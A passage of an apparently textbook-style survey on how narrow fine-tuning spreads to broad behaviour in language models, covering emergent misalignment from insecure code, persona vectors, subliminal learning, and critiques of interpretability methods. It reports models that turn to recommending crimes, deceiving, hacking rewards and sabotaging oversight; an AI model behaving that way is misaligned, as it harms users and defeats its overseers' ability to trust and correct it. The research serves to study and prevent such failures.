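The chat score moves about a quarter as far as the coding score, even though the training data contains no chat examples. The arithmetic is the same whether the shared activation represents something that code and chat have in common, such as a careless author, or results from two unrelated features that overlap. The gradient account therefore explains how a change spreads, but not why the two settings share a direction.

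The rule is an approximation for small steps. The gradients change during training, except in very wide networks trained at very low learning rates, where the relevant dot products stay almost constant. Most language models also train with Adam, an optimiser that rescales each weight's step separately, so a small but consistent part of the gradient can have a larger effect than the plain rule implies.

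### Insecure code and broad misconduct

The best-known case of such spread is emergent misalignment, which Betley and colleagues (2025) discovered by accident. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each paired with code containing a security flaw that the request had not asked for. Afterwards, the model sometimes praised dictators or recommended crimes when asked about things unrelated to programming.

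Two controls narrowed down the cause. Fine-tuning on secure code did not have this effect, so training on code was not enough to produce it. The effect also largely disappeared when the requests presented the same flawed code as material for a security course, so the flawed code alone was not enough either, and the purpose implied by the request mattered.

Nadaf (2026) points out in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* that the rate of misaligned answers depended heavily on the questions. Betley and colleagues found misaligned answers in 20 per cent of samples on eight selected questions, but in only 6 per cent on a set of 48 that they had fixed in advance. A second model scored each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counted as misaligned only if it scored below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence; the coherence threshold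 kept garbled text from being counted.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment at OpenAI and extended it to bad advice in eight areas, including health, law and car maintenance. Every set of wrong answers produced broad misalignment, and the matching sets of correct answers did not. A model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank when asked for quick ways to make money. Subtly wrong advice had slightly more effect than absurdly wrong advice.

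Wang and colleagues also produced broad misalignment with reinforcement learning, in which a model writes its own answers and receives a score for each. Earlier experiments had trained models on text from another model that was instructed to give wrong answers, so the text might have carried traces of those instructions. A score carries far less information than text. They take the result as a sign that broad misalignment is easy to specify, perhaps because the model already represents it.

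Replications on open models have given less consistent results. When Nadaf fine-tuned a Qwen model with 14 billion weights, training on insecure code led to misaligned answers 1.8 to 5.2 per cent of the time, and training on the educational version led to them 4.5 to 8.0 per cent of the time, which reverses the original contrast. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) found that susceptibility varied widely among eight open models, with the two newest the least affected. Deception increased in all eight, though it was already common before the fine-tuning. Coherence also fell in all eight, so some of the measured change may reflect lost ability. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that the effect is sensitive to minor properties of the training data. Most of the rapid recovery that a misaligned model seemed to make after a few good examples came from a difference in response length.

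### Looking for the spread in the gradients

If the first-order rule explains emergent misalignment, the gradients of insecure code should resemble those of harmful answers on other subjects. Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026), in *Follow the Gradient*, tested this with the 6,000 insecure examples and 6,000 closely matched secure ones. They scored each example by how closely its gradient resembled those of harmful answers the fine-tuned model had given to questions unrelated to code. A random insecure example outscored a random secure one 86.5 per cent of the time in a Mistral model and 60.4 per cent of the time in a Qwen model, where chance is 50 per cent. However, these models had already become misaligned, so the fine-tuning might have produced the overlap.

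Nadaf measured the overlap before any fine-tuning. On 75 groups of unrelated prompts, he calculated how far the first training step would move the model towards a misaligned answer. In 69 per cent of the groups, a step on insecure code would move it further than a step on the same code with an educational framing. The difference was only about 7 per cent of the movement common to both, and ordinary harmless chat would move the model slightly further in that direction than insecure code. The first-step effect also predicted how the model's preferences would shift over 375 steps, with correlations of 0.77 to 0.80, but this mostly reflected which prompts were easy to move by any training.

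The gradients thus contain a real but initially weak trace of the code's implied purpose. Almost any text shifts the model's answers, and the plain rule does not explain why a small difference in the first step sometimes grows into a large difference in behaviour.

### Persona features and persona vectors

Wang and colleagues looked for the shared direction itself. They used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features, trained on the kind of text GPT-4o had learned from before anyone fine-tuned it as an assistant. Their search had four steps:

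1. Run the original and the fine-tuned model on the same test questions, and record how much each feature's average activity rises.
2. Keep the 1,000 features of greatest interest.
3. Steer with each one, adding it to the original model to see whether misalignment appears and subtracting it from the misaligned models to see whether it recedes.
4. Read the texts that activate the features with the strongest effects.

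Ten features controlled misalignment most strongly. The strongest, which the team called the "toxic persona", responded to quotations from morally questionable characters and to role-play prompts meant to bypass a model's safeguards. Several others responded to sarcasm and satire. The increase in the toxic persona feature's activation separated all the misaligned models the team examined from the aligned ones.

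This suggests how training on a narrow task could change a model's behavior more broadly. A model trained on a lot of fiction and argument can represent many kinds of speaker. If it is then trained to give bad car advice, strengthening its representation of a malicious speaker makes that advice more likely and so lowers the training error, but that speaker would also give bad answers about money and politics. The malicious speaker corresponds to the second activation in the toy example.

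In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar features in four open models. Steering with single features made previously well-behaved models give misaligned answers up to 62 per cent of the time, and returned misaligned models almost to normal. The team searched a million web documents for the sources of these features and found recurring stories of villains, domination and harmful agents.

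Chen and colleagues (2025), working at Anthropic and elsewhere, obtained comparable directions without an autoencoder. Their method starts from a description of a trait, such as evil. It collects activations from a model under prompts that call for the trait and under prompts that call for its opposite, then subtracts one average from the other:

v = average activations with the trait − average activations with its opposite

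The result is a persona vector. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), developers can use it to monitor a trait, or subtract it while the model is running to suppress a trait that fine-tuning introduced. Chen and colleagues reported that narrow fine-tuning shifted models along such vectors, and proposed that these shifts explain emergent misalignment.

### Why the broad lesson may be easier to learn

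A model could in principle learn to write insecure code and change nothing else. The toy example shows one reason it might not. To raise the coding score by 0.136 without affecting chat, the weights would have to move by (0.136, 0), a distance of 0.136. The ordinary step raises the coding score by the same amount but moves the weights only 0.117, because it also uses the shared activation. The narrow change is therefore about 17 per cent larger. Training that favours small weight changes will tend to produce the broad one unless chat examples keep the chat score fixed.

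Turner and colleagues (2025) reproduced emergent misalignment in models with as few as half a billion weights. In a model with 14 billion, they reached 40 per cent misaligned answers with 99 per cent coherence, and the effect appeared even when fine-tuning was limited to a rank-one update of a single weight matrix. Soligo and colleagues (2025) then extracted a misalignment direction from each of several models trained on different kinds of bad advice and found that the directions were similar, mostly with a cosine similarity above 0.8. In a later paper, they argued that the general solution, being harmful on any subject, reaches a lower error than the narrow one, is more stable, and has more effect on the model's predictions for text like its pretraining data. On this view, the model already uses a general concept of harm but would have to build the unusual combination "harmful only about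 medicine".

In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) varied the training schedule to search for narrower solutions. They found no strong case in which a model learned the narrow task equally well and stayed better behaved elsewhere. This fits Soligo's argument, but changing the schedule is only one way to search, and there might be a narrow solution that ordinary training rarely reaches.

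### How far the change spreads

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, found that fine-tuned models tended to answer more harmfully when the original model's activations for a prompt were closer to those for the training examples. A single persona switch would suggest misconduct more or less everywhere. They took 822 real user prompts that a model could answer harmfully and measured, in the model before fine-tuning, how far each prompt's activations lay from the average for the training examples. Across 12 combinations of model and data, the rank correlation between this distance and harm averaged −0.73. Models that were only prompted to act evil showed no consistent pattern of this kind.

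The finding weakens the idea of a wholesale change of character, but it is roughly what the first-order rule predicts. In a linear readout, the dot product of two gradients is the dot product of the activations, so outputs for inputs with similar activations should change together. A deep network is more complicated, but the same tendency could make the effect decline gradually with distance. The rule does less well at explaining small changes in wording. Adding a random token to the end of a question could greatly alter how harmful the answer was, and distance did not predict these changes.

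Format also affected misalignment. Li and colleagues rewrote bad medical advice as code, and insecure code as advice, while keeping the content the same. Misalignment was on average 52.5 per cent lower in the code format. The test questions were conversational, so this again suggests that the change spreads more easily between similar inputs.

Their results also limit Soligo's claim of a common direction. In an Olmo model, the directions from medical and financial advice had a similarity of 0.77, but those from medical advice and insecure code had a similarity of −0.04. Datasets that the model represents similarly may therefore share a direction that other datasets do not.

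### Whether a persona direction causes the spread

Steering with a persona direction can produce misaligned answers even if fine-tuning did not work through that direction. A direction that only encodes, late in the computation, that a villainous answer is coming could pass the same tests. Adding it would produce villainous answers and removing it would suppress them, even if fine-tuning had first changed something much earlier in the computation.

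Wang and colleagues found that the persona feature's activity rose when only 5 per cent of the training examples were bad, although the misalignment score was still zero. This counts against treating the feature's activity as the whole cause of misalignment. The activity may need to pass some threshold before it affects the answers, or it may need other changes alongside it.

Ablation also gives mixed results. Li and colleagues removed the misalignment direction from an Olmo model trained on bad medical advice, and the share of misaligned answers fell from 4.48 to 1.30 per cent. Removing the direction found in a copy trained on insecure code instead raised the share to 15.28 per cent. Each direction may be part of the mechanism in its own model, but the second result shows that not every misalignment direction is a general on-off control.

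Intervening during training is a better test of what causes the spread. Before any harmful fine-tuning, Nadaf ran the Qwen model on identical replies under two prompts, one presenting the speaker as reckless and the other as cautious. He extracted a small set of persona directions from the differences in its activations, then removed these directions from the activations throughout fine-tuning.

| Intervention | Misaligned answers |
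|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning on bad advice | 27.7% |
| Persona directions removed during fine-tuning | 0.0% |
| The same number of random directions removed | 27.5% |
| Persona directions added to the original model, strongest usable dose | 45.4% |

Removing the same directions from a model that was already misaligned eliminated only 36 per cent of the misalignment, so the directions seem to matter more while misalignment is forming than afterwards. However, the intervention during training also stopped the model from learning the bad advice, and its score on the narrow task fell from 0.902 to zero. Because the model never learned the advice, the experiment shows that the directions matter for learning it but cannot show whether they also matter for spreading its effects to other behaviour.

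A related experiment stopped the weights from changing along the same directions but left the activations alone. This made no difference (26.6 per cent against 26.7), so training could evidently produce the same behaviour through other weight changes. Nadaf also cites work by Drake and Eberstadt in which steering a model away from the persona direction during fine-tuning raised misalignment from 24 to 51 per cent, possibly because training compensated for the steering. Each condition in that work had only one training run.

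*Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) looked for components instead of directions. Three of the five attention heads most closely tied to misalignment were in the same places in every fine-tuned model, and one model's activations there could partly replace another's. Persona directions are therefore probably one of several mechanisms at work for some kinds of training data. No experiment so far has blocked only the persona direction and stopped the narrow lesson from spreading while leaving the lesson itself intact. That result would be the clearest evidence that the direction carries the lesson from one setting to another.

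### From cheating on tests to other misconduct

Emergent misalignment could also arise without anyone writing bad examples. Reward hacking means earning a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring, such as by making a program pass its tests without solving the problem. MacDiarmid and colleagues reported in *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* (November 2025) that learning to cheat this way during reinforcement learning at Anthropic generalised to other misconduct.

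*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) found the same pattern in a later experiment. Misalignment rose when a model began to hack its rewards, but did not rise in training runs where the model never discovered the hacks. The timing suggests that the cheating mattered, rather than reinforcement learning itself. Wang and colleagues saw a narrower spread in models they trained to cheat on coding problems. Deception and sabotage of oversight increased, but the models scored zero for misalignment on the main test. The toxic persona feature was nevertheless more active.

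Inoculation prompting, which tells the model during training that the hacks are acceptable, kept misalignment close to that of models that had never learned to cheat. The model still cheats, but the cheating no longer implies a dishonest character, much as the security course made the flawed code harmless. The first-order rule offers a mechanism, since adding a prompt changes the activations on every training example and therefore which weights the training step changes. Nadaf found that such a prompt reduced the first step's push towards misalignment far more than scrambled text of the same length, although he did not track the effect to the end of training.

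*Shallow Beliefs* describes first training a model on invented documents that express the same belief, that reward hacking is compatible with good behaviour. The model defended this view in questioning and debate, but learning to hack still made it misaligned. Perhaps the belief was active when someone asked about it but not while the model was writing code, in which case it would hardly have changed the gradients.

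### Subliminal learning

Cloud and colleagues (2025) reported that a behaviour can spread through training data that have no visible connection to it. In their main experiment, a "teacher" model is told to love owls and continues lists of random-looking numbers. A filter discards anything that isn't a number. A "student", which starts as the same model without the instruction, trains on the remaining lists. The student then names the owl more often than before when asked for its favourite animal. The effect mostly requires the teacher and student to start from the same weights.

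The first-order rule explains why the starting point matters. Let δ be the difference between the teacher's weights and the starting weights it shares with the student. On some unrelated output h, the teacher and student then differ by about ∇h · δ. If the student takes a training step to reduce half the square of this difference, its weights change by

Δθ ≈ η (∇h · δ) ∇h

The dot product of this change with δ is η(∇h · δ)², which can't be negative. Imitating the teacher on any output therefore moves the student's weights towards the teacher's, or at least not away from them.

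In the earlier example, suppose the teacher's training has moved its weights by (0.1, 0.06), and a student with the original weights learns to match the teacher's chat score, which is 0.036 higher than its own. The student's weights move by (0, 0.06). Its coding score also rises by 0.036, about a quarter of the teacher's gain, although its training included no code. If the student had represented code and chat with perpendicular directions, its coding score would not have changed.

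*Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) stresses that this guarantee covers only the first step near a shared starting point, and that a student may drift elsewhere over a long training run. But the effect survives many steps in small networks. In *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, Li, Ying and colleagues (2026) used a network with ten outputs for recognising handwritten digits and a separate set of outputs with no task. A teacher learned the digits. A student then copied only the teacher's outputs with no task, on images of random noise, and became much better than chance at recognising digits. It could only have learned this through the layers that the two sets of outputs share.

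In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) found that giving a teacher language model an instruction such as "You love cats" acts much like adding a single direction to its activations, and that training a student on the teacher's numbers gives the student a closely aligned direction. Removing the direction while the teacher wrote its numbers eliminated nearly all of the effect. Undoing the change along the student's own direction removed more than half of its new preference. Across 16 animals, the preferences that the team could induce by steering were generally the ones that passed to the student.

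The gradients on the teacher's numbers pointed only weakly in this direction, and whether the preference transferred depended on the optimiser. With plain gradient steps, a few weights with very large gradients dominated the update and the preference did not transfer. It did transfer with Adam, which scales down the updates to those weights. The plain gradient rule therefore identifies the signal but doesn't predict the size of its effect.

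Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, consider subliminal learning fragile. LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights unchanged and learns a small correction to each weight matrix. The rank of the correction limits how many independent directions it can change. In their Qwen model, a preference for cats transferred best at rank 8 and one for eagles at rank 64, and neither transferred when they trained all the weights. The prompt mattered even more. A student trained with a prompt that called it ChatGPT mentioned wolves in 97.9 per cent of its answers under that prompt, but in only 0.9 per cent when the prompt called it Qwen. A test could therefore miss the preference simply because it used a different prompt.

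### Entangled tokens

In *It's Owl in the Numbers*, Zur, Loftus and colleagues proposed a more specific route, through the output layer. A language model scores each possible next token along that token's own direction. Tens of thousands of these directions share a few thousand dimensions, so they have to overlap, as in superposition. If the direction for "owl" overlaps with that for "087", raising one score also raises the other. A teacher model that prefers owls would then write "087" slightly more often, and a student that learned to write "087" would become slightly more likely to say "owl".

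They tested the link without any fine-tuning. When they told a Qwen model to love the number 087, "owl" rose from a probability of 1 per cent to become one of the five most likely answers for its favourite animal. Telling it to love 23 raised "cat" from 1 to 90 per cent. The linked numbers also tended to appear more often in the lists written by the matching teacher. When a teacher based on GPT-4.1 nano could use only tokens with a probability above 5 per cent, the success rate for owls fell from 60 to about 28 per cent, so unlikely tokens carried some but not all of the signal.

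*Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning* (2026) provides stronger causal evidence in a different setting, where a student model picked up a preference for a digit. When the experimenters replaced the digit's output direction with one perpendicular to those of its neighbours, the leaked preference dropped to zero. Directions that overlapped more with the neighbours' directions generally raised the digit's score more.

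Other results show that the output layer can't fully explain the animal experiments. Schrodi and colleagues left the entangled tokens out of the training data and the preference still transferred. They attributed the transfer to "divergence tokens", the places where teachers with different preferences would write different numbers, and masking those tokens eliminated the effect. Blank and colleagues add that a student that prefers cats never names the cat as its least favourite animal. If training had only raised the score of the word "cat", the student should name it as both its favourite and its least favourite.

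The prompting test can also be interpreted in more than one way. *Subliminal Prompting Beyond Static Geometry* (2026) distinguishes four possible meanings of a link between a number and an animal: the two vary together in the model's answers, their output directions are similar, an experimenter can read the animal from the activations, or those activations control the answer. Evidence for one is not evidence for the others. Models also differ in whether they represent a number as one token or several. In two Qwen models, an apparent reversal of the link disappeared when numbers were compared only with others of the same length.

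*Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) offers a rival explanation, in which the teacher acts much like a random network that turns a preference into an arbitrary pattern of numbers. Only a student with the same weights could trace the pattern back to the preference, which would explain why shuffling the numbers destroys the signal. This explanation is compatible with a steering direction, since the direction can have a meaning inside the model even if its effect on the numbers is arbitrary.

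### Tracing a failure to later training

If the copy of the model saved before training on the machinery complaints sorts the violin letter correctly, the developers can look for the complaints that caused the error. One way, based on the first-order rule, is to rank the complaints by how much a training step on each would raise the letter's "urgent" score.

Reddy and colleagues applied a similar ranking to a public collection of 939,343 fine-tuning examples. They removed the 20 per cent of examples whose gradients best matched those of unsafe answers, and models trained on the rest were up to 22 per cent less vulnerable to an automated attack on their safeguards. Filters based on the wording of the examples worked less well. Some of the removed examples were arithmetic stories or failed attempts to use a tool, which no reader would have marked as dangerous.

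Harmless chat can push a model in the same direction as insecure code, so a complaint's high rank does not prove that it caused the error. As with the insurer's letters, the company would have to retrain the model without the top-ranked complaints, then compare the result with a model retrained without the same number of other complaints. The shared direction could still be either a real concept, such as an unpleasant noise, or an accidental overlap. The test with whistles and cellos could help to settle which it is.

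## The case against trusting explanations of failures

The violin letter now has four possible explanations, and any of them might satisfy a manager who wants to know what went wrong. Sceptics consider this the central problem. People explaining a failure tend to accept the first plausible cause, and the tools for looking inside networks produce plausible causes even when there is nothing to find.

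Suppose an investigator collects several hundred letters that the model sorted wrongly and several hundred that it sorted correctly. The investigator then compares the two groups on every feature of a sparse autoencoder with 73,728 features, a size researchers have used for Google's Gemma-2-2B. Even if no feature is related to the errors, a statistical test with a 5 per cent false alarm rate will flag about 3,700 features. Some of those will have labels such as "deadlines" or "loud noises" that suit a story about urgent letters.

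In 2009, neuroscientists demonstrated the danger of false positives by putting a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showing it photographs of people in social situations. Because the standard analysis of the time did not correct for the number of places tested, it found places in the salmon's brain whose activity seemed to predict the emotions in the photographs. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux et al., 2025) argues that the study of neural networks has a similar problem that is harder to fix. The investigator with 73,728 features can demand much stronger evidence for each one, but that correction does not help when an explanation fits the measurements well but is wrong.

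### Heat maps from networks with random weights

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested whether heat maps depend on what a network has learned. They replaced the weights of trained image classifiers with random numbers, one layer or block at a time starting from the output, and compared each new heat map with the original. Randomising the weights destroys what the network has learned, so a heat map that is useful for debugging should change. In a second test, they trained networks on shuffled labels until the networks had memorised more than 95 per cent of them, and compared the heat maps with those from networks trained on the real labels.

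The plain gradient, which measures how much the score changes when each pixel changes slightly, passed both tests, and so did GradCAM, which works from the last convolutional layer. But guided backpropagation, which discards negative values on the way back through the network, produced almost the same heat map however many layers the team randomised. Its heat maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that uses no trained network.

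Another common method multiplies the gradient by the input:

Eᵢ = xᵢ · ∂S/∂xᵢ

Here xᵢ is the brightness of pixel i and S is the score for the class. In a picture of a handwritten digit, the background pixels are zero, so Eᵢ is zero there whatever the weights are, and the shape of the digit shows up in the heat map of any network, even a random one. With photographs, the outline of a bird was still recognisable after the team had randomised several blocks, but the signs of the values, which show whether a pixel counts for or against the class, were unrelated to the original ones. In simple networks, one version of relevance propagation is equivalent to this method, so Lapuschkin and colleagues were right to confirm the horse tag by editing the pictures.

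These tests rule out only some heat-map methods for debugging. But a method that passes could still highlight the wrong pixels, because a heat map can depend on the network's weights without showing what the network relies on.

### Looking for a cue that nobody suspects

In most demonstrations of heat maps, the researchers already know which cue to look for. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested the case where the user does not know. They took X-rays of hands, X-rays of knees and photographs of dogs, and added a hospital tag, stripes or a blurred background to the training images of one class. They counted a model as flawed if adding the cue to other images made it choose that class more than 85 per cent of the time, and as sound if this happened less than 10 per cent of the time.

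They tested four kinds of heat map and two other types of explanation. One scores how much a class depends on a concept the user defines with examples, and the other ranks the training images that most influenced a decision. When the team knew the cue and tested for it, the heat maps and concept scores usually picked up the tag and the stripes but did much worse with the blur.

Heat maps often highlighted the tag even when the model ignored it, so a highlighted tag was poor evidence that the model relied on it. The team compared each heat map with an ideal one that highlighted only the tag, on a scale where 1 means identical. For hand X-rays with a tag, heat maps from models that relied on the tag scored 0.65 to 0.81, and those from models that ignored it still scored 0.46 to 0.61. For dogs, the two ranges overlapped heavily, at 0.71 to 0.88 and 0.73 to 0.81.

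The team also ran a study with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model before. Participants rated whether they would recommend a dog classifier for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). Only some participants received a warning about possible spurious cues. The table gives the median ratings.

| Explanation shown | Sound model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Flawed model, no warning | Flawed model, warning |
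|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat maps | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Only the participants who had both the warning and the concept scores rejected the flawed model. Among participants without a warning, explanations lowered the flawed model's rating from 4 to 3, which is not a rejection, and the influential training images lowered the sound model's rating just as much.

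The team's other evidence about unknown cues is weaker. They compared heat maps from flawed and sound models on images without the tag, to imitate a user who has no tagged images. For hand X-rays, three of the four methods produced heat maps that differed between the models, with similarities of only 0.35 to 0.39. But a user with a single model has nothing to compare it with, and two sound models might differ as much. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, a 2022 paper whose full title defends some of these methods, also compares explanations from models with and without a spurious cue, so a user with one model would have the same problem.

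Lapuschkin and colleagues' method of grouping heat maps is a better reply, since it exposed the aeroplane padding, which no one had suspected. Their groups included pictures that contained the cue, whereas Adebayo and colleagues tested explanations without grouping them. The objection therefore holds for people who inspect explanations one at a time. Someone diagnosing a known failure at least has an input that contains the cue. But they also have a particular reason to worry about false alarms, since a heat map might highlight "violin" whether or not the model depends on it.

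### Removing transistors from a microprocessor

Ablation seems safer than a heat map because it changes the system and measures the result. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tried it on a system that engineers understand completely, the MOS 6502 processor. In a simulation of its 3,510 transistors, they removed one transistor at a time and checked whether the processor could still start the video games Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall.

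Removing any of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and removing any of another 1,560 stopped all three games. Removing any of the remaining 385 stopped some games but not others, and these included transistors that only one game needed. No transistor in the chip is specialised for a game. Each helps with some elementary operation, such as adding two binary digits, and a game fails to start if it needs that operation. It would therefore be a mistake to infer, as the usual reasoning does, that a transistor is specialised for Donkey Kong because only Donkey Kong needs it.

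The small number of games makes this mistake likely. Suppose a transistor performs a general operation that one program in ten needs, and the three games are independent of each other. The chance that exactly one of them needs it is

3 × 0.1 × 0.9² = 0.243

Suppose each of three games independently has a 10 per cent chance of needing a given transistor. The chance that at least one game needs it is 1 − 0.9³ = 0.271, and the chance that exactly one does is 3 × 0.1 × 0.9² = 0.243. About 90 per cent of such transistors that have any visible effect would therefore seem to belong to a single game. With 100 games instead of three, hardly any would.

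Observing the transistors without removing them was just as misleading. The activity of some varied strongly with the brightness of the last pixel displayed, but none of the examples Jonas and Kording present had a direct role in setting that brightness.

Jonas and Kording suggest that the experiment would have been more informative if the processor had repeated the same arithmetic operation at every step, because removing transistors could then have shown which ones that operation needs. Researchers can do something similar with a language model by choosing two inputs that differ in one respect, as with "violin" and "guitar". They can also test a component on many other behaviours before they name it. Yona and colleagues could have called their neurons "repetition neurons" if they had looked only at the failure with "poem", but the same neurons also mark the first token of ordinary text.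 These steps make ablation useful, but the objection still applies because a component's function remains a guess until someone has tested it on other tasks.

### Comparing an explanation with a random baseline

Méloux and colleagues propose treating every explanation as a statistical estimate. The investigator observes a limited sample of a network's behaviour and infers a simpler model that should answer certain questions about the network, such as what it would output if someone overwrote an activation. The error of an explanation e is

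L(e) = E[D(A(q), Sₑ(q))]

Here q is a question drawn at random from those the explanation should cover, A(q) is the network's actual answer, Sₑ(q) is the answer that the explanation predicts, and D measures how far apart they are. A low error means little if the same method would do as well on a network that lacks the supposed mechanism. The team therefore recommends a null model, such as a copy of the network with random weights. The investigator applies the method to B such copies and calculates

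p = (1 + k) / (B + 1)

where k is the number of copies on which the method scores at least as well as on the real network. A small p is evidence that the result depends on training. With 20 copies the smallest possible p is 1/21, or just under 0.05, so a useful test need not be expensive.

They tried this on BERT, an early language model, with probes that used its activations to predict whether a film review was positive. At every layer the probes did much better than guessing. But when the team trained the same kind of probe on 100 randomised copies of BERT, no layer of the real model did significantly better than the copies. With probes for parts of speech, only the real model's middle layers did significantly better than the copies.

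A probe can succeed on a random network because random layers scramble the input without destroying it. A review that contains "awful" still produces different activations from one that contains "superb", and the probe can learn to tell them apart. Comparing a trained network with a random one therefore measures what training added. It does not show that a layer lacks the information, since a trained network can use information that was already present in its input. The comparison can also support a finding, as in a third experiment, where the last layers of a Pythia model represented the locations of places significantly better than randomised layers did.

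Sparse autoencoders have a similar problem. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained them on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, and on copies with random weights. A second language model wrote a description of each feature, then used the description to pick out where the feature was active. In many cases the descriptions worked about as well for the random networks as for the trained ones, especially in the larger models. The descriptions worked no better than chance when the team gave each word a new random embedding every time it appeared.

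The features did differ. In random networks they mostly responded to one or a few tokens, while in the later layers of trained networks they responded to a wider range, as we would expect of more abstract concepts. Heap and colleagues claim only that a good score on this test is not evidence that autoencoders have learned something from training, not that they learn nothing from it.

Causal intervention, the usual reply to such results, also needs a baseline. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained autoencoders on Gemma-2-2B, with feature directions constrained to stay close to their random starting values. They then used the features to edit facts. For example, replacing some features of "Paris" with those of "Tokyo" should make the model place the city in Japan but still say its people speak French. The constrained autoencoders scored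 0.73 on these edits, and ordinary ones scored 0.72.

Directions that stayed "close" could still turn by up to 37 degrees, which left considerable room for learning. When the team froze the directions, the score fell to between 0.57 and 0.62, so training does help, but a random dictionary still did surprisingly well. The editing test trains a selector to choose which features to swap, and with tens of thousands available, it can probably find a useful combination among random directions. A successful edit is therefore weak evidence that the autoencoder found the network's own features.

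Korznikov and colleagues also built artificial data from 3,200 known features, some much rarer than others. Three of the four autoencoder designs recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the features, although they reproduced about 71 per cent of the variation in the data. The fourth recovered 43 per cent. All four found mainly the most common features. This is especially bad for diagnosing failures, because a rare error may well depend on a rare feature. The team presents its results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate autoencoders, not as proof that the method cannot work.

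### When several explanations fit

A random baseline cannot help choose between two explanations that describe the trained network equally well. Méloux and colleagues give a minimal example in which a network copies its input, 0 or 1, into two components, A and B, and outputs 1 if either is 1. The table compares the network with three candidate circuits, where any component left out of a circuit stays at 0.

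| | Input 0 | Input 1 | Input 0, A set to 1 | Input 0, B set to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Circuit with A only | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Circuit with B only | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Circuit with both | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

All three circuits reproduce the network's behaviour on ordinary inputs. We cannot pick one by simplicity either, because A alone and B alone are equally simple. The interventions in the last two columns rule out both, so the third circuit is the correct one.

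Causal intervention is thus a good reply when the investigator knows which interventions would distinguish the candidate explanations. In a large network nobody knows this in advance, and backup routes may operate only on some inputs. Méloux and colleagues recommend reporting every explanation that still fits, instead of choosing one. For the violin letter, the investigator might report that the insurer's claims and an overlap between directions are both still possible explanations.

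### Whether a large network can have a small explanation

Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, make a broader objection that better statistics would not answer. They argue that large networks are complex systems, like the weather, which meteorologists predict without tracing every molecule. The weights of an advanced model take up terabytes, but a person can keep only a paragraph of explanation in mind. If an account that short captured the model's behaviour, they suggest, a much smaller model could probably do the same job. A summary has to leave things out, and it is likely to omit the unusual cases in which failures occur.

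Skeptics also point to the poor track record of such explanations. One neuron in BERT seemed to have a clear meaning, but on another dataset it responded most strongly to different kinds of sentences. A team at DeepMind spent months tracing how the 70-billion-weight Chinchilla model performed one task, and the components they found worked less well when the format of the questions changed slightly.

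The argument about size is strongest against explaining a whole model. To explain one error, we only need to find what differs between a run that fails and a run that works. A web browser contains more code than anyone can remember, yet Zeller's algorithm reduced a crash to three user actions. Yona and colleagues traced the repeated-word failure to one or two neurons per model.

Some errors may have no such short explanation. If Gorton and Lewis are right about adversarial examples, an attack works through many small overlaps at once, none of which causes the error by itself. The complexity objection still applies to such failures, and an investigator cannot identify them from the error alone.

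Hendrycks and Hiscott prefer to study patterns of activity across many neurons, and to use them to detect or control traits such as honesty. This approach avoids having to trace every component, but it still needs baselines. A direction labelled "honesty" could improve a benchmark score for reasons unrelated to honesty, and comparing it with random directions would help show whether it had.

Supporters of mechanistic interpretability concede some of this. In their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write that it is unclear whether current methods are suitable or sufficient for the serious failures that behavioural tests miss. They also say that one of the field's risks is false confidence from partial or incorrect understanding.

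### Predictions fixed in advance

*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* accepts many of the sceptics' criticisms but argues that an explanation can help to evaluate a model if it is falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. None of the four families of methods it assesses clearly meets all three standards. Probing comes closest, with a "yes" for reproducibility and a "maybe" for the other two, while attention maps fail all three.

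Its main example is a model that translates "the doctor" into Spanish and has to choose a gender. Suppose every doctor in the training data is a man and every man is a doctor. A neuron that controls the masculine form could represent either the profession or the gender, and no test on similar data can distinguish the two. The model is biased if the neuron represents the profession, but may not be if it represents a gender stated in the text. The two readings make different predictions about a sentence that mentions a man who is not a doctor, so testing that sentence can show which is wrong.

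A feature that matches the model's behavior is stronger evidence for an explanation if the investigator chose it before seeing the results. Suppose an investigator picks one feature as the cause of the violin error and uses it to predict how the model will sort ten new letters. If the feature is irrelevant and each prediction has an even chance of being right, all ten will be right about once in 1,024 attempts. But if the investigator searches all 73,728 features for a match after seeing the results, about 72 irrelevant features will fit all ten letters by chance.

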